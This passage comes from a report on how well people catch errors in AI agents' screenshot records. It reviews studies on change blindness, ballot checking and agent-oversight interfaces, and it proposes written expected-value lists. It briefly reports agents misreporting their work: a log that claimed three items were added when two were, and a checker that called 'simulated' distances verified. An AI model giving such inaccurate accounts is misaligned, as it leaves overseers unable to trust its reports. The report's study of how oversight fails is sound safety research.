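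The action descriptions beside the screenshots may also shift the reviewer's focus. "Entered 12 in the quantity field" emphasizes the number. But if reloading the form changes the quantity, a description such as "Reloaded the order form" emphasizes the reload and leaves out the change.

### Account numbers

Online banks have long relied on customers to spot a wrong number. In one common arrangement, the bank texts the customer the payment details and a one-time code, and the customer is supposed to check the details before typing the code into the bank's website. This is meant to defeat malicious software on the customer's computer that swaps the destination account for a criminal's. The software can alter what the customer sees in the browser, but the text message travels by a separate route and shows the account that will receive the money, so the protection works only if the customer checks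 the account number in the message.

AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues (2008) tested this type of protection in *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization*. According to iTnews' *Web banking risk down to human error*, participants played customers of a simulated bank and made several payments. For some payments, the message showed an account number that differed from the intended one. Of these false payments, 21% went through when five or more digits were different, and 61% when only one was.

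AlZomai based his main conclusion, that 79% of users would avoid a realistic attack, on the lower figure. That makes sense for fraud, because a criminal has to use an account he controls, and its number is unlikely to differ from the intended one by a single digit. But an agent's typing error will probably be about one wrong digit, so the 61% is more relevant to reviewing screenshots.

The participants were comparing an account number with the one they had meant to pay, as a reviewer compares frame 9 with the instruction, so the result is evidence about careless checking more than about change blindness. They were also distracted by their immediate task, which was to copy the code that came after the account number. A reviewer's whole job is to check, which should help, but a reviewer has many more values to check than one account number. The participants also had none of their own money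 at stake, because the payments were simulated. The 61% therefore can't be used to predict how well reviewers, or people paying with their own money, would do.

### Key fingerprints

Comparing key fingerprints is a harder version of the same task. A key fingerprint is a short string of characters computed from an encryption key. Two people can check that nobody is intercepting their messages by comparing the fingerprints shown on their phones. If the strings differ, someone may have substituted a key.

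An attacker can't easily produce a key with the same fingerprint as another, but with enough computing power can find one with a similar fingerprint. In *Can Unicorns Help Users Compare Crypto Key Fingerprints?* (2017), Joshua Tan and colleagues tested whether people would notice the difference. They had 661 participants compare fingerprints in eight formats, some text and some pictures, and included a near match to simulate an attack. Participants missed 6% of the attacks in the best setup and 72% in the worst. They did badly when they had to pick the matching fingerprint from several options, although that would seem to force a comparison.

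The format of a text string affects how often people miss an error in it. In 2016, Sergej Dechand and colleagues tested six text formats for key fingerprints on 1,047 people. People missed more near matches in hexadecimal strings, which mix digits with the letters A to F, than in plain digits. They did best when the fingerprint was turned into sentences. This doesn't show that people will notice a wrong email address made of words, because near matches in the sentence format differ by at least one whole word, while dana.reeves@example.com differs from the right address by one letter.

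Attackers who can match only part of a fingerprint generally match the beginning and the end, because they assume people check those parts and skim the middle. Software that shortens long strings to their first and last few characters encourages this habit. A reviewer with the same habit could miss the recipient error in the carton order. Both addresses begin with "dana" and end with "example.com", and the extra "s" is between those parts, just before the @ sign, so a glance at the two ends would show no difference. It is a guess that people read email addresses this way, because a name, unlike a fingerprint, can be pronounced and has a familiar shape.

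### Changes on a phone screen

In *The Case of the Missed Icon* (2012), Thomas Davies and Ashweeni Beeharee found both change blindness and inattentional blindness on handheld devices, even though a phone's whole screen fits in the middle of the view. People missed more changes when the screen had more separate items, and they identified newly inserted objects more often than changes to existing ones.

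Both results are consistent with the laboratory experiments on photographs and simple shapes, which is some evidence that those experiments apply to software. They also suggest that a phone agent's record isn't necessarily easier to review than a desktop agent's. A phone screen shows fewer fields at once, but the same form takes more scrolling.

Screenshots can also omit the messages that announce a change. Liu and colleagues point out that agents miss interface states that appear only briefly or only while the pointer is over a button. A reviewer of the agents' screenshots will miss them too. For example, a form might show "Quantity updated" for a second during a reload, between two screenshots.

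### Types of change compared

The next table lists the kinds of error a reviewer might meet, with the closest evidence for each. "Inference" means that the cited work did not test that kind of change, so the entry is based on a similar one that it did test. The rows are not ranked, because the studies measured different things in different people.

| Type of change | What makes it hard to see | Closest evidence | Strength |
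|---|---|---|---|
| Digit swap (12 to 21) | Same digits, same width, both believable | In the test by AlZomai and colleagues, 61% of payments with one wrong digit went through | Moderate for a wrong digit; inference for a swap |
| Added digit (12 to 120) | The number still begins as expected, and the box stays the same size | The same payment test, which altered digits | Inference |
| Near-identical address | The beginning and end match, and the name is familiar | Tan and colleagues found that 6% to 72% of near-matching fingerprints got through | Moderate for random strings; inference for email addresses |
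| Date (14 May to 4 May) | Both dates are valid, and the wrong one may be a default that never changes | In the study by Tang and colleagues, a third of people changed a harmful pre-selected setting | Inference |
| Unit or currency (US$ to A$) | The number beside it stays the same, and the two units are close in meaning | Sturt and colleagues found that readers miss changes between similar words | Inference |
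| Extra item | It may lie below the visible part of the basket | Davies and Beeharee found that people identify insertions more often than other changes | Moderate that additions stand out when visible; inference for baskets |
| Missing item | It leaves nothing to look at, and the other lines close the gap | Qiu and colleagues found that people take longer to notice a disappearance | Weak, because accuracy was about the same |
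| Ticked box | The mark is tiny and the label stays the same | The pre-selected settings used by Tang and colleagues | Weak, because those pages were designed to mislead |

An extra item is the only type of error that the evidence suggests is easier to detect, and only if the item is visible in the screenshot. If the agent adds a second product and the screenshot shows only the top of the basket, the reviewer's best clue is the changed total, and a changed number is one of the harder things to notice.

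Reviewers may notice an added digit more easily than two swapped digits, though the evidence doesn't settle this. Changing 12 cartons to 120 makes the number longer and multiplies the price by ten, so the reviewer has a second chance to notice the error when the total appears. An order for 21 cartons costs less than twice as much as an order for 12, so a reviewer who doesn't know the price of a carton has no reason to find the total odd.

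### Small changes with large effects

Reviewers look at what changes most on the screen, but the size of a change has little to do with its importance. Suppose each screenshot of the carton order is 1280 by 800 pixels and each digit takes up 10 by 16 pixels. When the quantity changes from 12 to 21, at most 320 pixels change, or about 0.03% of the image. An advertisement of 300 by 250 pixels covers 75,000 pixels. If another advertisement replaces it between two screenshots, more than 200 times as many pixels can change, with no effect on the order. Scrolling down the form can change nearly everything in view and doesn't affect the order either.

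A quantity change that alters 320 pixels of the screenshot can add nine cartons to the bill. Dropping the "1" from 14 May moves the delivery ten days earlier, when there may be nobody at the warehouse to receive it. An extra letter in the recipient's address can send the confirmation to a stranger or to no one.

A small slip in routine spreadsheet work can also cause a large loss. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026) classifies 121 published failures collected by the European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group. Ordinary slips in formulas, data entry and data handling account for 71 of them. Consequences across the whole collection range from embarrassment to fines, restatements of accounts by billions of dollars and, in at least one case, a death. In one category of failures, someone sent or published the wrong file, though every value in it was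 correct. The group collects failures because they were serious, so we can't tell from the collection what share of small errors do harm.

Many wrong values do no harm. While building their tasks, Hu and colleagues reran them 17,857 times with one intermediate value altered, such as by moving a date by a day or a week, scaling an amount or changing a yes to a no. In about a third of these runs, their checks detected no effect, and the final outputs and stored data matched those of a correct run. In the rest, the altered value made a later check fail or changed the outcome. The same edit to a date can therefore be harmless or ruin the task, depending on what later steps do with it.

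Zuiderbaan and colleagues showed with photographs that a change can be easier to find when it affects something important. Anyone can see what matters in a photograph of a helicopter, but on an order form the digits in the quantity field look just like those in the product code, the postcode and the price of an unrelated item. A reviewer who doesn't have the instruction in mind can't tell which to check.

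## What people miss when they check a real agent's record

In a few studies, researchers have watched people check an agent's actual work. These studies give more direct evidence of what a reviewer of agent screenshots will miss than research on photographs, key fingerprints and bank messages does. The fullest account comes from the three Magentic-UI studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. The participants all worked at a large technology firm and had some experience of agents. In the first study, they ran the agent themselves and checked its work as they went along. In the other two, they came back to a finished task and judged whether the result was correct.

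### Running three tasks at once

Participants in the first study started three tasks at once, as people might when they leave an agent to work while they do something else. The agent had to add a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant to a shopping cart, save a list of every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and calculate how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times in a year. Participants could change the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again, so the results reflect the combined work of the person and the agent.

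Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the outcome was wrong in one of nine attempts at the pizza, five of ten at the recipe list and ten of twelve at the aquarium passes. These figures may include errors that participants noticed but didn't fix, so they aren't miss rates. The researchers also marked generously. They accepted the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something different, and they didn't count three reasonable but incomplete recipe lists as wrong.

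In the pizza attempt that went wrong, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The agent's log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, although the cart in the browser held only two. To find the error, the participant had to count the items in the cart and compare them with the order.

With the aquarium passes, the agent's most common error was estimating the youth ticket price when it couldn't find it. This happened to six participants, and the three who noticed still didn't reach the correct answer. Few participants spotted the other assumptions in the calculation. Three noticed that ticket prices vary by day, but they disagreed about which price to use. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, one because of a question from Magentic-UI and the other because they happened to be watching at the right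 moment.

Participants' checking habits help explain these results. Four focused on the final answer rather than the steps, and four others looked further only if something in the answer seemed wrong. Someone with the second habit would accept the carton order, because 21 cartons doesn't look odd. Seven participants used the screenshots to check, but nine complained that the text, plans and screenshots were wordy, repetitive or hard to understand.

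### Why a reasonable process persuades people

In the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether a shorter summary of the record would help. Eight of the 12 participants had also taken part in the first study. Each participant judged nine answers to questions that the agent had researched on the web, mostly questions that no single screenshot could settle. They could answer "yes", "no" or "insufficient information to confirm".

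The researchers made three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. A citation summary explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. A specification listed what had to be true for the answer to be right, such as a train search set to Friday if the user asked about Friday, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. All three came with screenshots that the researchers had highlighted in yellow to show the relevant parts, and the full record was available beside them.

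| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 427 seconds |
| Citation | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 294 seconds |
| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 542 seconds |

The summaries may not account for the whole gap between 39% and 65%. Each kind of summary had its own three questions, so the errors people looked for with the specification may have been easier to find. People also spent the longest on the specification and went back to the full record eight times while using it, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citation summary. Some of the benefit may have come from that extra reading.

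When participants accepted a wrong answer, their most common reason was that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that it seemed logical for the agent to have visited the website and its directory of people. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still copy the wrong number from the right page. The flowchart made it easier to mistake a sensible plan for a correct answer because it displayed the plan most prominently. The carton order would look equally sensible as a flowchart, since the agent opens the form, enters a quantity, types the address and submits the order.

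But attention to the process sometimes helped. One participant found an error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether the writer of a review had a child, which the question required. Participants also felt lost when a summary left out the order of events.

People also felt reassured simply because evidence was present. One participant approved a wrong answer because the information they would have relied on was visible. Five participants didn't open every screenshot when several supported the same point, and six believed they had checked thoroughly when they had missed something.

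### Faster checking with the same number of misses

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recruited 12 new people and compared two interfaces. The baseline was a copy of Magentic-UI's record with a magnifying tool. The new interface added the specification, yellow highlights in the text and screenshots, and links from requirements to the evidence for them. Each person judged four answers, two of them wrong, with each interface. The researchers varied which questions went with which interface to even out differences in difficulty. Participants had about five minutes per question and could use the web freely.

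With the new interface, accuracy was 77% instead of 73%. People who found an error did so about 40 seconds sooner, and people who missed one were more confident in their mistake. To express the size of each difference, the researchers used Hedges' g:

g = J × (new average − baseline average) / s

Here s is the typical spread of the individual scores, and J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. For confidence in missed errors, the averages differ by 1.18 points and the spread is about 1.34, which gives an effect size of 0.88 before the correction and about 0.85 after. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

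| Measure | Baseline | New interface | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when the person found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence in a missed error, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The intervals for accuracy and time include zero, so these results are compatible with no real difference. The interval for confidence barely excludes zero. It was also calculated as if each answer came from a different person, although the same people gave several answers.

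The new interface's highlights and checklist didn't help people catch more errors overall. Participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with both the baseline and the new interface. Accuracy was 73% with the baseline and 77% with the new interface, or 35 and 37 correct judgements out of 48. The published averages for each type of judgement show that this difference arose because participants rejected two right answers with the baseline and none with the new interface.

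People missed the wrong answer in 11 of 24 judgements (46%), but with so few judgements the underlying miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 65%. The judgements also covered only four different wrong answers, which may have been unusually hard or easy to detect.

The rise in confidence could matter in practice. With the baseline, participants' confidence averaged 5.05 when they accepted a right answer and 3.64 when they accepted a wrong one. With the new interface, those averages were 4.71 and 4.82. Sending every low-confidence approval for a second check would have helped an organisation find wrong answers with the baseline, but hardly at all with the new interface.

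The checklist may have caused some of this misplaced confidence. When the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the researchers gave that requirement a green tick, and they suspect that the ticks reassured people. An automatic checklist could also tick unmet requirements if it relied on the agent's reports. Participants also tended to check whatever was easiest to verify. Nine checked the arithmetic, for example, and some of them missed an error elsewhere in the task.

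### What the three studies leave open

The 46% miss rate measures how often participants failed to catch wrong answers, not how often they experienced change blindness. They were judging research answers, which can be wrong because the agent overlooked a page, relied on a poor source or made a bad assumption. Catching such an error doesn't usually require noticing that a value differs between two frames. The new interface also combined highlights, a checklist and links, so the study can't separate their effects.

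The researchers measured judgements, confidence and time, but not where people looked. Two participants' remarks come closest to showing that people had trouble seeing details. One said they struggled to find a small piece of information on a busy screenshot in the baseline, and another thought they might have missed a detail without the highlight.

Many participants also redid the task themselves in the browser, which may have made results with the two interfaces more similar. Redoing the task can check a ticket price but not a finished order. Several participants said they wouldn't make this much effort in everyday life.

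All of the participants worked at one technology firm and reviewed one agent. This could bias the results in either direction, because people who know agents well may check them more skilfully or trust them more readily. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study, has a similar limit, since 12 of the 17 developers interviewed worked at the same company. They gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made the work easier to review afterwards, so their experience may not extend to records with hundreds of screenshots.

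### Watching an agent on manipulative pages

Tang and colleagues tested supervision on 16 web pages, each with one design meant to manipulate the user, such as a pre-selected setting or an extra item slipped into the basket. Each participant did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator doing the other eight. They could pause the recording. Letting it continue counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement. Participants didn't know the study was about manipulation.

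People avoided more of the manipulations when they supervised Operator. For pre-selected settings, the share who avoided the manipulation rose from 33% to 80%. Tang and colleagues report an improvement in 14 of the 16 tasks, but in their own figures the avoidance rate rose in ten, stayed at 100% in four, and fell in two.

Operator accounts for part of the supervised participants' success. When the researchers ran it by itself on the same pages, it avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. On those 11 pages, a supervisor could succeed by not intervening. The other five pages are a better test of the person, and there the avoidance rate averaged 54% for people supervising the agent and 33% for people working alone. Each page's rate is based on only about a dozen people or fewer. The agent's questions also alert the supervisor that a decision is needed,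 and participants almost always examined an action when the agent asked them to confirm it. Someone reviewing screenshots gets no such prompt at the frame where 12 becomes 21.

Supervisors seemed to see less of the page than people who did the task themselves. They reported no awareness of a manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when people worked alone. Four said they had looked only at the item the agent selected, and two had inspected only the tab it opened. One participant accepted the agent's choice of bin bags and realised only on returning to the site that the bags might be a smaller size. Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunnelling. It resembles inattentional blindness, because people follow the agent and overlook the rest of the page, but the evidence is self-reports and a seven-point difference.

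Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and the video, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. Speed isn't a problem with screenshots, since a reviewer can look at each one for as long as necessary. But a reviewer who reads the agent's text alongside them still has to divide attention between the two.

### Avoiding errors and catching them

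Supervision can make a bad action less likely, or it can help the person catch one that happens. The results from Operator combine these two effects. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated them in a study of 48 people on live websites. The study compared four strategies that differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and how closely the person stayed involved.

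The choice of strategy affected how often people encountered problematic actions more reliably than how well they corrected them. Agents took fewer problematic actions under strategies based on a plan, but people didn't become correspondingly better at intervening once such an action was visible. Chen and colleagues suggest that people intervene when they can recognise a risky moment as one that needs their judgement. This matters for reviewing screenshots because the reviewer is too late to prevent a problematic action and can only respond to it, which is the ability that improved less.

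### Errors planted in a spreadsheet

No published study appears to have planted altered values in an agent's screenshots and counted how many people found them. *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) came closest, but it planted errors in a live spreadsheet. Thirty participants played teaching assistants and solved arithmetic problems while an agent copied students' scores from a reference table. The researchers told the agent to fill three columns of 16 entries each, and to introduce two random errors after filling each column.

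Each session lasted eight minutes. A correct entry earned three points, a blank earned nothing and a wrong entry lost 12 points. Leaving both errors in a column earned 14 × 3 − 2 × 12 = 18 points, while correcting them earned 48. The researchers chose this penalty because people in pilot studies overlooked errors when it was smaller. The points didn't affect participants' pay.

Participants followed the agent in three ways, with two sessions for each. The first was an ordinary chat window. The second added a small window with written summaries, which stayed visible during the arithmetic. The third was Sidekick, whose window also showed thumbnail screenshots and changed colour when the agent ran into trouble. When participants returned to the spreadsheet, Sidekick replayed the agent's actions with a spoken or written summary.

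An average of 2.51 errors remained per session with chat alone, 2.32 with the written summaries and 1.31 with Sidekick. Sidekick's improvement over both alternatives was statistically significant. Participants didn't spend significantly more time monitoring the agent with Sidekick, and their arithmetic scores weren't significantly lower.

These averages don't give a miss rate, because Chang and colleagues don't report how many columns the agent completed in each session. An average of 2.51 remaining errors would be 42% of the six planted errors if the agent completed all three columns, or 63% of the four planted errors if it completed two. The remaining errors may also include some that the researchers didn't plant.

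It is also unclear which part of Sidekick helped. Twenty-one participants mentioned the colour signal, but Sidekick turned its window yellow only after more than three actions in a row had gone wrong, so two isolated wrong scores wouldn't normally trigger it. The replay may have helped more with the planted errors, since it took people back to the cells the agent had just filled. One participant described using it to check the latest cell.

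The planted scores resemble the carton order more than the research questions do, because a wrong score is a believable number in an ordinary box. But participants could catch it by comparing the spreadsheet with the reference table, without remembering an earlier view. They were also doing mental arithmetic, which probably made checking harder than it would be for a reviewer with nothing else to do. The study shows that people leave small wrong values in an agent's work even when an error loses them many points, but it doesn't measure how well they compare two frames.

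People notice errors much more easily when there is a clear sign of failure. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants readily identified faulty programs when the displayed checks failed, but they missed many of the faults that passed those checks. One person interviewed for the same research said they hardly looked at what an agent did unless it wasn't working. Such a person would have no reason to check an order that went through with the wrong quantity.

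### Four ways to miss an error

Researchers usually sort failures by what the agent did wrong. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), for example, uses 16 categories, including selecting a wrong value or entity. The reviewers in that study examine runs they already know have failed, whereas someone checking an order doesn't know whether there is an error to find. When that person misses an error, it is more useful to ask where the check failed than what the agent did wrong.

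| Kind of miss | Cases from the studies | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Not opened | Five participants in the second Magentic-UI study skipped some of the screenshots behind a claim | Whether the skipped screenshots would have changed their judgement |
| Opened but not seen | Four of Operator's supervisors looked only at the item it had selected | Whether their eyes passed over the rest of the page |
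| Seen but judged acceptable | A participant noticed that a recipe was missing but thought five out of six was good enough | Whether this was a mistake or a sensible decision |
| Impossible to see in the record | The agent never scrolled to the recipes it should have listed | Whether a hint, such as the section's heading, should have been enough |

Change blindness is one cause of the second kind of miss, but not the only one. Some of the observed misses are hard to classify. The person with the incomplete food order relied on the log, but may also have glanced at the cart without counting the items. Three of the six people whose agent estimated the youth price didn't notice, and they may have skipped the relevant text or read it without seeing the problem.

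Any of the first three could explain why a reviewer approves 21 cartons instead of 12. A reviewer who reads only the action descriptions may never open frame 7. Another may open it and miss the number. A third may notice 21 and assume the supplier sells cartons in packs.

A better screenshot viewer would help with only some of these misses. A highlight won't help someone who never opens the frame, and someone who has already noticed the wrong value needs a reason to question it. In the coding study, for example, Dissanayake and colleagues found that some participants had evidence of a defect in front of them but misinterpreted it, while others ran generic checks that could not have revealed the defect.

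Researchers would need to know which frames people opened, and ask them what had changed, to distinguish failures of seeing from other failures. *Omo* (2026), which describes an interface that gives each project its own virtual room, proposes a study that asks similar questions. Participants would return to projects after a short break and again the next day, and in some cases an agent would have made an unexpected change. A return would count as correct only if the person could state the original goal, explain what had changed and give a suitable next instruction.

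*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* provides some evidence about errors that nobody could see in the record. In 72% of its failed runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure became apparent. In the other 28%, a reviewer would have had no such warning, although the failure itself might have been visible later. These percentages may not carry over to screenshots, which can omit some of that evidence.

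In 41 of the 68 runs that contained contradicting evidence, an agent received the evidence but no agent mentioned it, so a reviewer who read only the agents' text would see no sign of the problem. In 19 others, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One automatic checker noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

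## Checking screenshots against a written list of expected values

A reviewer who pages through the carton order has to remember three values across ten screenshots unless they are written down. An expected-value list, made from the instruction before the review, contains the correct value for each consequential field. The reviewer compares the list with a single screenshot and sees the correct and actual values together, so the check doesn't depend on noticing a change between screenshots.

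The closest equivalent that researchers have measured is voters checking a machine's output against choices they know. Researchers have deliberately altered ballots to count how many voters notice.

### How to make and use the list

The procedure has four steps:

1. Before opening the record, write down each field whose error would cost something, and its correct value.
2. Find the last frame before the step that can't be undone, such as placing an order or sending an email.
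3. Read each listed field in that frame and compare it with the list.
4. If a value is wrong, look back through the record to find where the error arose.

An error matters if it leads to unwanted spending, a missed deadline, deleted work or information sent to the wrong person. For an order, the list would usually include the product, quantity, unit, delivery date, address and the recipient of any message. It should also include fields the agent may not have changed, because a default can be wrong.

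Writing the list first keeps the agent's values out of it. A reviewer who has already read "21 cartons" in the agent's summary may copy the number or think of reasons for it. Pasting values from the instruction is safer than retyping them, since the reviewer can make typing errors too.

The reviewer checks the last frame before the irreversible step because values in earlier frames may have changed since. In the carton order, a reviewer who ticked off the quantity in frame 4 would approve a wrong order. Frame 9, the order summary, shows what the supplier is about to receive. If that frame omits a field, the reviewer can use the latest frame that shows it, but should treat the value as unconfirmed because the page could have changed it afterward.

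Reading the confirmation page is also worthwhile, in case the site recorded something different from what the form showed. By then it is too late to stop the order, though the reviewer may still be able to call the supplier.

Applied to frame 9, the list gives this result:

| Field | Expected value | Value in frame 9 | Where the error arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 12 | 21 | Between frames 4 and 7, when the page reloaded |
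| Delivery date | 14 May | 4 May | In frame 3, as a default that the agent never changed |
| Recipient | dana.reeve@example.com | dana.reeves@example.com | In frame 8, when the agent typed it |

All three errors show up as mismatches with the list, including the date, which never changed between frames. The recipient is the easiest to overlook even with the list, so the reviewer needs to read the address letter by letter or have software compare it.

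Knowing where an error arose shows what needs fixing. For the quantity, the remedy might be to check the form again after every reload.

In a record with hundreds of frames, the reviewer can use binary search to find where a value changed. The reviewer starts with a frame where the value is right and a later one where it is wrong, checks a frame about halfway between them, and repeats this with the half that contains the change. Each check roughly halves the range, so 200 frames need at most eight checks. The field has to be visible in the frames checked, and if the value changed more than once, the search finds only one of the changes.

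### Voters who don't look

In many American polling places, voters make their choices on a touch screen and the machine prints a paper ballot for them to check and cast. Faulty or malicious software could print a name that the voter didn't choose. Only the voter knows whom they meant to choose, so the safeguard depends on the voter noticing the error.

*Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore, 2020) reports a mock election with 108 people in Houston. Participants received a slate, a list of candidates to vote for, and kept it throughout. The ballots had 5 or 40 contests. When participants pressed the print button, an experimenter secretly printed a ballot with either one vote or 40% of the votes changed. The candidates had famous names, such as Mark Twain and Thomas Edison, so that participants would recognise them as voters recognise real politicians.

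Only 19 people noticed a change. But Kortum and colleagues had also recorded who examined the printout, and just 25 people did. The low overall rate therefore breaks down into two parts:

P(notices) = P(looks) × P(notices, having looked)

0.176 ≈ 0.231 × 0.76

Of the participants who got reminders to check, both on the ballot and from the experimenter, 44% examined the printout, compared with 2% of those who got no reminder. Kortum and colleagues conclude that people can find errors on their ballots but mostly don't try.

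If people miss an error because they don't look, adding a required step to the procedure may be enough. If they look and still miss it, they need a better display or a different way of comparing. For someone reviewing an agent's record, looking means opening the right frame and reading the right field, so a reviewer who opens frame 9 and reads only the delivery address hasn't looked at the quantity.

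The 76% success rate among those who looked comes from only 25 people, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 89%. Those who chose to look may also have been more careful than the rest. Participants counted as successful if they found just one change, although a ballot with 40 contests could contain 16. The share of changed votes they found may therefore have been lower than 76%.

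Earlier experiments used the review screen that some voting machines show before voters cast their ballots. Everett (2007), in *The Usability of Electronic Voting Machines and How Votes Can Be Changed*, had the machine add or remove whole contests on that screen. Of the 53 people who saw an altered screen, 17 noticed. In a second experiment, the machine switched votes to another candidate or to none, and 37 of 100 people noticed.

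Everett didn't directly record who checked the screen, but the number of changes offers a clue. In the experiment with added and removed contests, 32% of people noticed when there were two changes, and 32% noticed when there were eight. Suppose everyone had checked the whole screen, and each change had the same independent chance p of being noticed. With two changes, that would mean:

1 − (1 − p)² = 0.32

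With eight changes, the share of people who noticed at least one should then have been much higher:

1 − (1 − p)⁸ = 1 − 0.68⁴ ≈ 0.79

The actual 32% fits better with about a third of people checking the screen and the rest skipping it. Everett drew a similar conclusion from the switched-vote experiment, where the number of changes also had no significant effect. Yet 95% of participants in that experiment said they had checked somewhat or very carefully. A reviewer saying they checked a record is therefore weak evidence that they read each field.

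In Everett's experiments, people who noticed a change had spent longer on the review screen. This doesn't prove that spending longer made them notice, because someone who finds a problem may well stay on the screen to work out what happened.

In a follow-up to Everett's work, *Now Do Voters Notice Review Screen Anomalies?*, Campbell and Byrne (2009) explicitly instructed voters to check the review screen. They also marked contests without a vote in bright red-orange and added party labels beside the candidates' names. Even then, only 50% of voters noticed the changes, according to slides by Byrne (95% confidence interval 40.1% to 59.9%). That is better than Everett's results, but Campbell and Byrne changed several things at once, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the instructions.

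### Prompts and written slates

For *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020), Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues set up a mock polling place in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The ballot used 13 contests from the city's latest midterm election, and the researchers modified real voting machines to print one wrong choice on every ballot. The 241 participants thought they were testing a new type of machine. An observer counted participants as having looked at the printout if they appeared to examine it for at least two seconds.

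The researchers varied what participants received to help them check:

| Help given | People | Looked at the printout | Told a poll worker about the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 40% | 7% |
| A sign above the ballot scanner | 30 | 13% | 7% |
| A reminder on arrival | 30 | 47% | 7% |
| A reminder after printing that the paper was the official record | 25 | 92% | 16% |
| A question after printing about whether they had reviewed each selection | 31 | 39% | 13% |
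| A slate, with the reminder about the official record | 13 | 100% | 38% |
| A slate, with the question about each selection | 21 | 95% | 86% |

The reminder that the paper was the official record made people far more likely to look at the printout, but it doesn't seem to have made those who looked more likely to catch the error. Without any help, 36 people looked and six reported the error. After the reminder, 23 looked and four reported it. Assuming that everyone who reported an error had also looked, about one in six of those who looked reported it in both groups.

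This is much lower than the 76% in Kortum and colleagues' mock election, probably because the voters in Houston had a slate to compare with the printout. Two seconds also isn't long enough to compare 13 contests. In Bernhard and colleagues' data, people who noticed the error took an average of 121 seconds between printing and submitting the ballot, compared with 43 seconds for those who didn't.

When participants had a slate and heard the question about each selection, 18 of the 20 who looked reported the error. Few people looked when they heard the question without having a slate, so the slate seems to have been essential. With the reminder about the official record, though, the slate made no statistically significant difference. These groups were small, and Bernhard and colleagues warn that slight changes in wording may matter.

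The slates in this study were random lists of candidates, so the result may not apply to other kinds of lists. Participants may have checked carefully because they were trying to follow an unfamiliar instruction. Of the 26 who voted exactly as the slate directed, 73% noticed the error. Eight others departed from the slate, and only one of them noticed.

In Everett's experiments, people with a slate were also more likely to notice changes. When the machine added or removed contests, 52% of people with a slate noticed, compared with 12% of those without. When it switched votes, 60% of people with a slate noticed, compared with 18% of those without. Everett used invented candidates, so people without a slate had to remember names they had only just seen. The results therefore overstate how much a slate helps someone voting for a familiar politician, but the task closely resembles reviewing someone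 else's order, where the addresses and product codes are new to the reviewer.

Everett gave another group a slate with instructions to leave some contests blank, and only 31% noticed a switched vote. That wasn't significantly more than in the group without a slate. One possible reason is that a list with gaps is harder to match line by line with a full screen. If so, an expected-value list should have an entry for every consequential field, even when the entry is "leave empty".

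One participant in Bernhard and colleagues' study found a vote for Congress on the printout that they couldn't remember making, but thought they might have. Four others who noticed a change also thought it could have been their own mistake. With a written list, a reviewer who sees 21 cartons in a screenshot but has "12" on paper doesn't have to wonder whether they misremembered the order.

The timing of the reminders also seems to have mattered. A sign and a reminder on arrival had no significant effect, while spoken prompts between printing and submitting the ballot increased error reporting. For agent records, this suggests showing reviewers the list just before they approve the task, as well as explaining it in training. Asking about each value is probably better than asking whether the order looks right.

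Voters were also more likely to notice changes in prominent contests near the top of the ballot. By analogy, a reviewer working from memory might check the product and price but neglect the delivery date, which a written list would put on its own line.

### How accurately people compare when told to

Kortum and Byrne returned to the question with new colleagues in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (2022), this time requiring participants to check the ballot. They told 64 people that their job was to find any differences between the printed ballot and how they had voted, and warned them that there might not be any. Participants had their slates in hand and marked the errors they found.

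Participants saw 1,440 contests in all and made four mistakes, an overall accuracy of 99.7% (Kortum and colleagues give it as 99.8%). They failed to mark three altered contests and marked one unaltered contest by mistake.

Overall accuracy isn't a detection rate, because most of the contests were unaltered. Kortum and colleagues don't state how many they altered, but the design of the experiment allows an estimate. Short ballots had one or two changes and long ballots had one or ten. If each of these four groups had 16 people, the number of altered contests was:

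16 × (1 + 2 + 1 + 10) = 224

The results then divide as follows:

| | Marked as an error | Not marked |
|---|---|---|
| Altered contests | 221 | 3 |
| Unaltered contests | 1 | 1,215 |

On this estimate, people found 221 of 224 changes, a detection rate of 98.7%. Someone who marked nothing would have found no changes but still scored 84% for overall accuracy, because the 1,216 unaltered contests would have counted as correct.

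Most of the altered contests were on long ballots with ten changes each. A wrong order may contain only one wrong value, so the 32 ballots with a single change are more relevant. If all three misses happened on those ballots, the miss rate for single changes would be 9% at worst.

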